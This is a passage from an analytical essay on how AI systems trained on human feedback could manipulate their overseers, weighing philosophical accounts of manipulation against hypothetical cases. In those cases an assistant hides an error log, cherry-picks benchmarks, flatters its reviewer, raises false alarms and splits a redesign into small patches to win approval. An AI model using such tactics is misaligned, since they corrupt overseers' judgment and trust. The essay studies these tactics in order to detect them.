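Every version of herself that the person could become must consider the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the researchers add a second requirement, *Pareto efficiency*. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be changed to be better for one version without being worse for another.

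This objective allows some influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can talk them into either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the objective permits the system to persuade them either way.

Bob's case leaves only inaction, because his natural self objects to every exposure. Diana's case also leaves only inaction, so she stays on the couch. The condition also becomes stricter as a system becomes more persuasive, because each outlook it could talk someone into adds another version of that person who can veto its actions. If an assistant could convince Mara that all software is immoral, that version of her could block a patch that every other version wants. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is very conservative, and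 suggest that where it permits only inaction, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

### Why a shorter planning horizon is not enough

Influencing Bob brings a benefit only from the third step, so developers could remove some incentives to influence him by preventing the system from planning that far ahead. A system with a horizon of two exchanges can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and it has no incentive to give up reward now for gains beyond that horizon.

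Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for real-time reward. They consider a deterministic setting where a person can change from one cognitive state to another but not back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without the change, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will change her. Any fixed amount of reward lost in changing her becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

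But a system with a short horizon also fails to account for later losses. Users click on clickbait at once and only later become disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead will keep serving clickbait to users who still trust it, whereas one that looks further ahead may stop because the later losses outweigh the early gains. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon might also make it worthwhile for the system to build addictive habits, which take time to form. In an example they constructed, one kind of influence is worthwhile only at horizons of six to fifteen steps. A developer who doesn't know which kinds of influence are available to the system can't tell whether to lengthen the horizon or shorten it.

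It can also be hard to say what a system's horizon is. A recommender may choose one video at a time by predicting how long the user will keep watching that day. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the viewing that its own choices produced, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that planned the whole session. Some influence needs no planning. The argument for speed and Mara's verdict fall within the same review, so an assistant rewarded for that single verdict already has a reason to make the argument.

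### Whether counsel and manipulation differ in principle

Forbidding manipulation directly, instead of changing the scores, would require defining it, and some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can do that without first spelling out human values. An informal argument for this doubt, from an AI safety forum, uses the example of a well-meaning system that has to explain something important to a person who knows much less. The system will simplify, leave out details and emphasise whatever helps her follow, but a skilled manipulator does all of this too. Requiring truthfulness doesn't distinguish the two, since even the whole truth can mislead when told in a carefully chosen order.

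The remaining test seems to be whether the person understands the matter better at the end. But understanding is hard to measure, and a system rewarded for producing it is again aiming at a particular state of her mind. Judging whether an omission was fair also requires knowing what mattered to her, so the definition again depends on the values it was supposed to do without. Partial measures are still possible. Designers can ban extreme practices even if there is no sharp boundary, and a system whose values are close to people's has less need to manipulate them.

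In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post about designing safe AI modelled loosely on the human brain, Byrnes argues that the ordinary concept of manipulation is confused. If someone tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, we trace the act back to the trickster's will and say that Ahmed was only an instrument. On Byrnes's account, this treats a person's will as if it had no causes, but all of Ahmed's desires have causes, including his biology, his upbringing and whoever spoke to him last. As an AI system gets better at predicting people, it will have less use for a concept that depends on ignoring those causes.

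Byrnes says that people's goals are also under-determined. They haven't worked out what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation they are expressing a vague preference about how they should work it out. He adds that we tend to call an influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't, and gives the self-help title *How to Win Friends and Influence People* as an example. He worries that a system with its own goal and a sincere aversion to manipulating anyone could shift people's standards a little at a time while classifying every step as helpful advice.

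A commenter on the post replies that one can define deception without mentioning free will. In this definition, one party states falsehoods or partial truths, the other predictably forms false beliefs and acts on them, and the result serves the first party's preferences. This seems right, and it covers the hidden error log in (g). It doesn't cover the argument for speed in (h), because Mara may end up with no false beliefs. Byrnes's scepticism is therefore most convincing for preferences, which is also where the accuracy tests stop working.

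He also wants a stronger definition than most uses of the concept require, one that would hold up while a very capable system searched for ways around it. People can agree about the clear cases of manipulation without such a definition. But if a system is trained to stay just inside the boundary, the unclear cases are the ones that matter.

### Comparing people with what they would have wanted anyway

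*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) offers one possible substitute for a definition. Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that helps people correct it. The paper proposes that a system's only overriding goal should be to keep a designated person, its principal, able to understand, guide, modify and shut it down. A system can defeat this purpose by disabling its off switch or by persuading the principal not to use it, so the proposal needs some way to count persuasion as interference.

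According to Byrnes, Harms admitted in 2024 that he could not formally separate good influence on a person's values from bad. As a stopgap, Harms suggested that the system penalize any difference, good or bad, between the principal's values and those she would have had if it had done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage the system even from talking about the history of philosophy.

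Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only *terminal* values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The system may tell her that a shop is closed, which changes her plan to go there, but it should not tell her intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much she cares about them. In Harms's own example, he was driving home and took a detour because an accident had closed the road. The news changed his route, but he still wanted to get home and still judged outcomes in the same way. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he knew of no way to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of system he studies.

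Separating plans from preferences makes the problem much smaller. Most advice changes what people do to get what they already want. If their preferences stay fixed, the advice can be judged by whether it accurately describes what each option leads to, which is a question of fact. When the assistant points out a failing test, Mara may change her mind about approving the patch, but what she wants from a patch stays the same.

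But the separation isn't always visible. Someone who stops eating pork after learning how pigs live may say that she always cared about animals and only now knows what farming involves. Another person might say that the same facts made her start caring. Neither can easily check whether she is right, and a system trying to influence them could claim that any change came from learning facts and left their values as they were.

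The inaction baseline has its own problems. Without the system, advertisers, colleagues and other AI systems would still have influenced the person, so what she would have wanted isn't necessarily what she would have worked out for herself. Harms partly allows for this, since he would let the system tell the pig stories if they were needed to offset some other pressure and keep her near the baseline. It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing, because a recommender, for example, has to put something at the top of the page. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the default and admitted this was somewhat arbitrary. If the assistant has worked with Mara for a year, "nothing" could mean silence in today's review or never having worked with her, and those two baselines differ by a year of its advice.

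Byrnes also considers a more demanding baseline, namely what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good circumstances. Influence towards those conclusions would count as counsel, and influence away from them as manipulation. This baseline would let a system help people change for the better, but Byrnes doubts that such reflection always has a definite result, or that we would like the result if it did. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that even if a person has a "true" reward function, nobody can access it, because people cannot give feedback from an ideal state of mind and no method can reliably correct for all their biases.

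### Leaving the line to people

Another commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that there is no sharp line but thinks people can draw a good enough one. The user would tell an AI system not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases so she can decide. The system would need a good sense of her judgment and a strong motive to follow her instructions, but not a definition of manipulation.

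A third commenter imagines that this system also has a slight preference for a future full of pink ponies. It could choose, from all the conversations that the user wouldn't call manipulative, the one that leads to the most ponies. She would approve of every step, although she would have been horrified to hear the outcome described in advance. The defender answers that an honest system would tell her about this preference if she asked, and she could then stop it. The critic replies that the system could steer her away from asking.

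Their exchange is partly about when she makes the judgment. If she judges during the conversation, the system can influence her standard for manipulation, so her judgment has the same weakness as her verdict on the patch. A judgment she makes beforehand, or one from someone outside the conversation, is harder to corrupt. Byrnes would add that over many years even outsiders are only a partial protection, because AI systems could gradually shift the culture that all of them learned their standards from.

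The timing also matters for what Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, calls the problem of *legitimate value change*, which is to explain why some ways of changing a person's values are acceptable and others aren't. The phrase is useful because it leaves open whether her original values deserve protection and whether her later ones are an improvement. Growing up, reading novels and having children all change people's values, and few people would want an AI system to prevent that.

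A commenter in the same discussion of Byrnes's post proposes calling a process of change legitimate if the person would, in advance, defer to the opinions it leads to. The proposal uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, a person should adopt now the opinions she expects to hold later, because her later self will know more. The well-known exceptions include opinions she will hold when drunk, or after someone has systematically lied to her about what she saw. The proposal explains why many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more.

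By this test, a brainwashed person's later gratitude doesn't make the brainwashing legitimate. The test can also distinguish Bob from Diana. Diana may well say beforehand that her opinion of exercise is more reliable after a run, but Bob would not say that his opinion of conspiracy theories will be more reliable after a month of watching them. The formal model left out this difference. But people can be wrong about what to trust. A man who grew up in a closed sect might reject in advance any reading that would lead him to leave it, and by this test the reading would then be illegitimate. The commenter offers the test as a convenient definition and says that what makes a process legitimate is still a big question.

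### Mara's change of mind and a religious conversion

These accounts differ on whether the assistant may argue Mara out of her preference for readable code. Final reward favours the argument because she ends up giving the fast patch seven points. But if she would have received the plain patch without the argument, then arguing for the fast patch and delivering it fails the test of unambiguous desirability, because her original preferences give the plain patch seven points and the fast patch four. A patch as readable as the plain one and also faster could pass.

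Under Harms's restricted baseline, the answer depends on why Mara liked readable code. She may have wanted it because unclear code tends to break during busy sales. If the assistant then shows her that slow checkouts lose the shop far more orders than bugs do, it has changed her plan, but she still wants a shop that works. Or she may have valued clear code for its own sake, as a matter of craft, and the assistant has weakened that value. The conversation might be identical in both cases, and Mara might not know which one describes her.

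The day before, she would probably have trusted an opinion she formed after hearing good cases for both speed and readability, but she might not have trusted one she formed after an hour with an assistant that had learned from thousands of reviews which arguments make engineers give in. We can't tell from the bare description of (h) which of these happened.

Suppose a lonely man asks an assistant to help him live a long and healthy life. The assistant predicts that a congregation would look after him, so it persuades him to convert to a religion. It chooses the religion for the social support, regardless of whether the teachings are true. He joins, makes friends, stays healthy and is grateful.

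His feedback after the conversion will be sincere and very positive. Even his original preferences may favour converting him, because he asked for a long life and conversion is an effective way to get one. As with Derek, serving his first goal means turning him into someone with different values. The inaction baseline counts heavily against the conversion, since he would not have become religious on his own. But it would also count against an assistant that answered his questions about faith because he wanted to explore it.

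The conversion fails the test of unambiguous desirability if the man would have been appalled beforehand at the thought of becoming devout. If he would have been surprised but glad of the company, it may pass, as long as every other version of him agrees. But the assistant could presumably have converted him to a rival religion instead, and that version of him might believe his actual religion leads to damnation. Human judgment doesn't easily settle the case either, because one overseer might regard religious instruction as ordinary education while another regards it as manipulation.

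The assistant also had the simpler option of telling him that he would probably do better with people around him and listing nearby congregations, choirs and walking groups. This would have changed his plans for the week. If he later came to share the beliefs of a congregation he joined, the assistant would not have set out to bring that about.

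## Reasons, teaching and bypassed judgment: accounts based on how the overseer is moved

The lonely man could have become devout because a theological argument convinced him, because a congregation was warm to him, or because the assistant told him for weeks that his old friends were avoiding him. If he ends up with the same beliefs and wishes in each case, comparing him before and after won't distinguish the three. Most philosophers who write about manipulation would still distinguish them, because they look at what happens in his mind as he changes.

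Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers someone good reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most definitions of manipulation fall roughly into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family implies a different kind of damage to Mara's judgment.

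### Bypassing reason

On this account, persuasion works through a person's reasoning, while manipulation bypasses it. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, a message too brief to notice would make viewers buy a drink without weighing anything up. An overseer manipulated in this way would give verdicts that don't depend on what she thinks of the work, as if someone had wired a battery to the thermometer's display.

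Almost nothing that people call manipulation works like this. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He succeeds only because the voters reason. They infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him. Mara also reasons in nearly all of the nine cases. Even hiding the error log works through her sensible inference that a run without visible errors probably went well.

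A looser meaning of "bypass" would count any influence that isn't itself a reason, but this includes far too much. The philosopher Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of a book on manipulation, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. He adds that no sentence influences people by its literal content alone. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical taunt, and the listener has to tell which from the way the speaker says it. If such cues bypass reason, then all speech is manipulation. (Some philosophers say instead that the influence must escape the person's notice, which raises separate questions about concealment.)

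Defenders of the account therefore usually say that manipulation either bypasses someone's reasoning or *subverts* it, meaning that it engages their reasoning but makes it work badly. Gorin considers several increasingly broad meanings of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each.

In the narrowest sense, the manipulator causes a state of mind that interferes with reasoning. For example, officials who want a law that will give them more power first frighten the public, because frightened people give too much weight to whatever promises safety. But a manipulator can also use an existing weakness. In another of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old woman insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor has privately decided not to give her. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it. She then turns it down, though she would have kept demanding it if he had said that 90%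 survive.

One could say the doctor subverted her reasoning by keeping it from serving her own aims, which included getting every treatment available. Gorin answers with a case about two cousins, Jacques and James. Jacques believes that only God gives life meaning and that a meaningless life isn't worth living. James, who will inherit Jacques's money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James seems to have manipulated him, even though Jacques's reasoning served his own beliefs and values throughout.

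Gorin's last cases are also meant to defeat a version of the account in which reasoning should lead people to what they really have good reason to do, whatever they currently believe. In this version, James kept reasoning from doing so. In Gorin's example, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her only sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She did what she had good reason to do, and for those reasons. If she later read his journal, she could still reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along. Gorin infers that someone can manipulate people using only good reasons and sound arguments.

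A defender can reply that the journal is evidence about the man, not about her own judgment. She trusted him on good evidence, and what he told her was true. This reply may not save the definition of manipulation, but it works well for feedback. If an assistant reviews Mara's options honestly for a year, her verdicts in that year are sound, even if it is building her trust to get a bad patch approved later. The damage occurs only when it presents the bad patch. Manipulation can therefore occur without tampering, and a developer who wants accurate feedback needs a definition of tampering first.

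The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more recent version by the philosopher Massimo Renzo. In his view, a manipulator uses a person's ability to respond to reasons, rather than switching it off, to get her to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The main worry the encyclopedia raises is that "reasons" can mean many things, including objective reasons and those that follow from a person's own beliefs. This ambiguity matters little when Mara is judging a factual question about the patch, but more when her reasons depend on values that the assistant may have just changed.

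### Trickery, and whose standard makes a state of mind faulty

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts the levers of a machine. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting:

- A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only when it is relevant to the matter at hand.
- A desire should fit what she believes she has most reason to do.
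- An emotion should suit the situation and make its features stand out only as much as they matter.

On this account, a person acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, which they can do with true statements as well as lies. In Noggle's example, Jill is afraid that her employer will lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs because she gives in more easily when she is anxious. Her fear is reasonable, but it has no bearing on which family they should visit.

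The account's main advantage is that its verdict depends on the direction in which an influence moves someone, not on the technique. Suppose a person cares too little about a famine, and a friend vividly describes starving children to her. The description works through her feelings, but Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling" because the friend is trying to get her to give the suffering its proper weight. An account on which all emotional influence is objectionable would imply that the friend acted wrongly.

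A tricked overseer's reasoning may be flawless, but it starts from a false belief, a misplaced fear or too much attention to the wrong fact.

Noggle considers three standards for what counts as faulty, which are an objective standard, that of the person influenced, and that of the influencer. An objective standard seems unpromising to him because nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant, and reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or just annoyance. He chooses the influencer's standard, partly to match lying, since someone who asserts what he believes is false has lied even if it turns out to be true. He also wants people to be able to tell when they are breaking a rule against manipulation, and they can't always know what someone else considers ideal.

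On Noggle's account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, although Noggle thinks he may be doing something worse. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard.

Noggle's choice may be right for assigning blame, but it is wrong for detecting tampering, where the standard for questions of fact should be the truth. If someone drops a thermometer and it then reads three degrees high, the reading is wrong even if he believes it. Similarly, if the assistant mistakenly believes a broken patch is sound and convinces Mara, her verdict is just as wrong as if the assistant had lied.

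For preferences, the most natural standard is Mara's own. Noggle objects that an influencer who doesn't know her standard could then manipulate her without realising it, but a developer looking for damage can accept this. A harder problem is that her standard may be different after the conversation, so the developer still has to choose between the earlier standard and the later one.

Cohen argues that people can manipulate someone without causing any faulty state of mind. In one case, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over A, and Gabby doesn't mind which she gets. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B, then to move from B to C, and finally from C to D. Each step is reasonable and Gabby is content with the result, but she has been a pawn in Daphne's plan. In another case, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front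 of his children. The father gives, in line with his own values. A defender of Noggle could reply that the beggar merely drew attention to a relevant fact, as a good adviser would, and that what bothers us is the stalking.

An assistant could use Daphne's technique on Mara. Suppose it expects her to reject a complete redesign of the checkout, so it submits the redesign as five small patches over a month. She judges each patch accurately and approves them all. Her judgment is undamaged, but nobody asked her about the redesign as a whole, so her employer would be mistaken to treat her five approvals as a judgment of it.

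Cohen also argues that causing a faulty state of mind isn't enough for manipulation. In Cohen's example, a couple on a bad date explain abstract ideas to each other without arguing very carefully, and each goes home with a few badly supported beliefs. Neither has manipulated the other, because both had tacitly agreed that the talk was mostly a way to pass the time. Mara and her assistant have no such agreement, and careless arguments would damage her verdicts whether or not they count as manipulation.

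### Pressure short of coercion

A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about what he wants and needn't cause any false belief, yet people call nagging manipulative, along with guilt trips and peer pressure. Neither of the other accounts deals easily with such tactics.

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea, but takes it because refusing would be awkward and might sour their relationship. Faden, Beauchamp and King classified this as manipulation, because the doctor controls the patient more than a persuader would, but the patient can still refuse. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver count an incentive as coercion rather than manipulation when it is so strong that one couldn't reasonably expect any rational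 person to resist it.

Pressure can't be the whole of manipulation, since a conjuror's misdirection involves none, and most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation. It also isn't clear that all pressure is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing a different view, mentions a man who keeps offering rational arguments to a woman who has made it clear that she doesn't want them. He is putting pressure on her, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her.

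In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle later tried to unify the two accounts. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts against her own better judgment. Giving in is then a mistake, just as a false belief is, and manipulation in general is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. One might doubt this, because the patient could sensibly decide that staying on good terms with his doctor is worth taking a harmless pill, and then he would not be making a mistake.

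Unlike trickery, pressure can distort a reviewer's verdict without changing her belief. Mara may believe that a patch is faulty but approve it anyway because the assistant has resubmitted it eleven times and she wants to go home. Her belief is accurate but her recorded verdict isn't, as if the thermometer's sensing element worked but someone were holding the needle. A colleague could discover this by asking her privately about the patch, whereas a tricked reviewer would repeat her mistake. Pressure isn't the main influence in any of the nine cases. The flattery in (f) comes closest, because turning down someone who has just praised you is awkward.

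### Teaching, clarification and rational persuasion

An act is *teaching* if it leaves the learner better able to judge new cases for herself, including cases in which the teacher is wrong. The last condition distinguishes a lesson from training in agreement. Suppose Mara reviews 20 faulty patches from the assistant and 20 from other sources, and these invented figures show how many faults she catches:

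| | Assistant's faulty patches | Other faulty patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
| After a full lesson in reading traces | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 32 of 40 |
| After a lesson that omits the assistant's usual faults | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 21 of 40 |

The selective lesson may have been entirely true, and it has improved her overall record, but it has also made her worse at catching her teacher's mistakes.

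Conversely, a good lesson may contain things that aren't quite true. Cohen quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who said that a teacher must sometimes give a rough and somewhat inaccurate notion of a difficult point to explain an easier one. The assistant might begin by telling Mara to read the operations in a trace as if each happened in an instant, although they overlap. This is still teaching if she ends up able to do without the simplification. It would no longer be teaching if the assistant never corrected it, and so kept her from seeing faults in its own patches that lay in the overlaps.

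*Clarification* tells someone what she is being asked without changing the standard she uses to answer. In (c), the assistant explains the two meanings of "fast" and says which one the patch achieves. To test whether such a message only clarifies, one can show it to a reviewer who already understood the question and knew what the patch achieves. If it does, her verdict should stay the same.

The check is less helpful if Mara had neither reading in mind when she wrote "keep checkout fast". She then has to decide what she wants, and the assistant can influence her decision by leaving out a third reading or by making one sound more attractive. It has clearly gone beyond clarification if it tells her she must have meant the reading that its patch satisfies.

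*Rational persuasion* changes a judgment by giving reasons, and its effect depends on how good those reasons are. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" instead of justifications, so a bad reason may serve as well as a good one. Gorin later described manipulation similarly, as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Both descriptions suggest testing whether the influence would still have worked if the claim had been false or the reasons bad.

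Cohen gives an example of an influence that fails this test without any falsehood. People waiting for a photocopier are more likely to let someone go ahead of them if she gives a reason, such as being in a rush. According to the research he cites, "because I have to make some copies" works just as well, although everyone in the queue has to make copies. He also describes a speaker who silences a listener with a valid proof. The listener can't follow it and is too embarrassed to say so, so an invalid proof would have worked equally well.

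The test is easier to apply to many cases than to one. Suppose Mara is about to reject 100 sound patches and 100 faulty ones, and the assistant responds each time. If it points to evidence she can check, it might change her mind about 60 of the sound patches and five of the faulty ones. If it compliments her instead, it might change her mind about 30 of each. Only the evidence has an effect that depends on whether the patch is sound.

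Ordinary testimony seems to fail this test. When the assistant reports that all the tests passed, Mara believes it, and would have believed it even if it were false. She can't rerun everything, so a rule against such influence would make her job impossible. The best answer is to apply the test to her trust in the assistant as well as to each report. If she checks a sample of the assistant's reports and would stop believing them if they often proved wrong, her trust depends on the merits even when a particular belief does not.

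Gorin's man with the journal passes the test, since his advice would presumably have failed if it had been bad. The test therefore doesn't capture everything people mean by manipulation, but it does capture one way of damaging a sensor, which is to make its reading depend on something other than what it is supposed to measure.

### The nine cases compared

The table shows how each account classifies the assistant's nine influences. In the last column, which applies the test of dependence on merits, a "yes" is a bad sign.

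| Case | Does it bypass or subvert her reasoning? | Does it trick her? | Does it put pressure on her? | Would it work with a false claim or bad reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Failing test | No | No | No | No, because she can run the test |
| (b) Lesson in traces | No | No | No | No, if she can try it on traces with known faults |
| (c) Clarification | No | No | No | Partly, as she takes its word for what the patch achieves |
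| (d) Selected benchmarks | On the broader meanings of "subvert" | Yes, through what she attends to | No | Yes |
| (e) Confident tone | Disputed | If it suggests more certainty than the evidence supports | No | Yes, if every patch gets the same tone |
| (f) Flattery | Yes | Usually, through unearned goodwill towards the patch | Slightly | Yes |
| (g) Hidden error log | On the broader meanings of "subvert" | Yes | No | Yes |
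| (h) Argument for speed | No | Only if the argument is bad | No | Not if she checks its facts; unclear for its values |
| (i) Exaggerated danger | Yes, through fear | Yes, through a false belief | No | Yes |

The accounts agree about the failing test and the lesson, and the hidden log is objectionable on all but the pressure account. The accounts give less guidance about tone, which a cover note can't avoid having. People sometimes defend *nudges*, which steer choices through how options are presented, on similar grounds. They argue that a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and so may as well choose the order that helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

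The cover note in (e) can be harmless from one assistant and damaging from another, depending on whether the assistant's tone varies with the evidence. If the assistant sounds confident about patches it has tested thoroughly and hesitant about the others, Mara can learn something from its tone, and she would be right to check the patches it sounds hesitant about more closely. If it sounds equally confident about everything, its tone raises her opinion of good and bad patches alike.

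A deliberately flat tone also influences the listener. In one of Cohen's examples, Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and intends to follow it himself. Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm while he explains the idea. Cohen considers this manipulative, but it lets Rachel respond to the reasons instead of to Michael, so her decision depends more on the merits than if he had spoken naturally. A plain cover note would help Mara in the same way if she habitually rejected anything that sounded like a sales pitch.

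The selected benchmarks in (d) resemble the doctor's remark about the 10% who don't survive, since in both cases the speaker chose a true statement for its effect. But the patient could have worked out the survival rate by subtraction. She went wrong because people respond differently to two descriptions of the same fact. Mara can't work out the other eight results from the four she saw, and even a perfect reasoner who didn't know they existed would be misled. An account based only on flaws in reasoning therefore doesn't cover her case. Noggle's does, because his ideal for belief requires attention to all the relevant facts, so deliberately leaving some out counts as manipulation.

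In (d), the merits test should be applied to the conclusion Mara is supposed to draw, that the patch is faster, rather than to each of the four test results. Each result passes on its own, because if the patch had lost one of the tests, Mara could have discovered this by rerunning that test. But the conclusion fails, because the assistant could nearly always have found four good results for a patch that wasn't faster.

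Full disclosure doesn't entirely remove the problem. Cohen describes a person who wants his listener to be furious with a colleague over a blunder. He reports everything truthfully but waits several sentences before mentioning that somebody else was responsible, and by then the listener is already angry. An assistant could likewise list all twelve benchmarks with the four successes first, counting on Mara to form her opinion before she reaches the rest.

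The false alarm in (i) combines a vivid emotional appeal with a false claim. The appeal alone needn't be manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Noggle would likewise allow the assistant to describe vividly how angry customers will be if the double sales continue. The alarm becomes trickery when the assistant falsely says that Mara could lose every customer's records.

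Gorin discusses a case that looks more favourable to the lie. A doctor uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her considered judgment but that her depression makes difficult. Gorin counts this as manipulation but doesn't think it is wrong, because the patient isn't responding adequately to reasons and she has good reason to make the decision. Mara also has good reason to check the patch carefully, but she isn't ill. The assistant could have told her that the locking code was risky and asked her to read it line by line.

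The merits test gives two answers to (i). Mara's decision to check every line doesn't depend on the real danger, since the warning would have frightened her just as much over a trivial patch. But her verdict depends more on the patch than it would have without the warning.

The argument for speed in (h) shows a limit of the test. The assistant might say that slow checkouts lose the shop more orders than unreadable code does, and one can ask whether Mara would have noticed if this were false. But it might also say that a customer's time matters more than a programmer's comfort. No measurement would show this to be false, so there is no comparable fact to vary. One can still ask whether a muddled version of the argument would have persuaded her equally well. If so, that would suggest that something other than the argument persuaded her.

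Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Noggle and Cohen each published a book on the question in 2025, and De Marco and Davies's *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* then announced two special issues about it. In the first, scheduled for September 2026, Noggle and Cohen present their views and reply to each other. The second, scheduled for March 2027, contains commentaries by four other philosophers. Noggle still holds that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Cohen thinks no definition will succeed, because manipulation is a cluster of features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree.

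Cohen compares two versions of a conversation in which David truthfully tells Dina that people who could help her career will be at a party. In both, David hopes she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked David whether she should go, but thinks David manipulated her if he approached her, knowing that she is attracted to him and may read more into the invitation. The reason David gives her is equally good in both versions, and Cohen argues that we recognise the difference through our understanding of people, not through a definition.

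The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature that makes someone call an influence manipulative and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Mara's employer can find out whether the assistant sounds equally confident about good and bad patches, and object if it does, without deciding whether a confident tone is manipulation.

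## Intent, concealment and indifference to truth: accounts based on the influencer

In both versions of Cohen's story, David gives Dina the same truthful reason to go to the party. If he manipulated her in only one of them, part of the difference must lie in what he wanted, what he hid, or how he chose his approach. Several accounts define manipulation by such features of the influencer. These accounts are harder to apply to Mara's assistant, which may not have aims in the way David does. Training adjusted it until reviewers approved more of its patches, and nobody decided that it should give compliments.

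### Influence that stays hidden

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion and coercion are open, so the person knows what is happening and can explain afterwards why she acted. A manipulator keeps her from noticing the influence or from understanding how it works, so she can't take it into account.

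Susser and colleagues illustrate this with two stories about a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, her friends keep putting fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. She knows what they are doing, so they haven't manipulated her, even though she decides badly. In the second, friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink and has no idea that they planned it. Susser and colleagues say that these friends did manipulate her, although she agrees that she ought not to drink. Under an account based on how she reasoned, this probably wouldn't count as manipulation, since her friends gave her relevant information and she responded sensibly.

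The usual objection is that people can manipulate openly. In Barnhill's example, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels her trip. In Gorin's, an employee competing for a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse. Susser and colleagues reply that if the targets could not resist, this was coercion, and if they could, they were simply moved by bad reasons.

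Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, finds this reply implausible. He adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why they appear but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, an attempt stops counting as manipulation once the target sees through it. A car salesman who appeals to every customer's pride in the same way would manipulate only those who didn't notice. The obvious remedy would then be to educate the customers and leave the salesman alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection by also criticising "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

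Which side is right about the word matters little to Mara's employer. If she approves a faulty patch because the assistant has openly worn her down, her verdict is wrong whether he calls this manipulation, coercion or a bad reason. Tampering therefore does not require concealment.

It is also unclear what the influencer must conceal. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three candidates: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and how the influence was produced. If concealing how it was produced is enough, any unlabelled AI-written text that influences people is manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, as long as people's ordinary assumptions are reliable. Smokers assume that health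 officials want to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

Mara probably assumes that the assistant wrote its cover note to describe the patch. If training shaped the note to win approval, her assumption is wrong. But Susser and colleagues also require someone to have intended the concealment, and it is hard to say who did. Her employer may have told her how the training works without either of them realising how it had affected the cover notes.

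### Would the influence survive disclosure?

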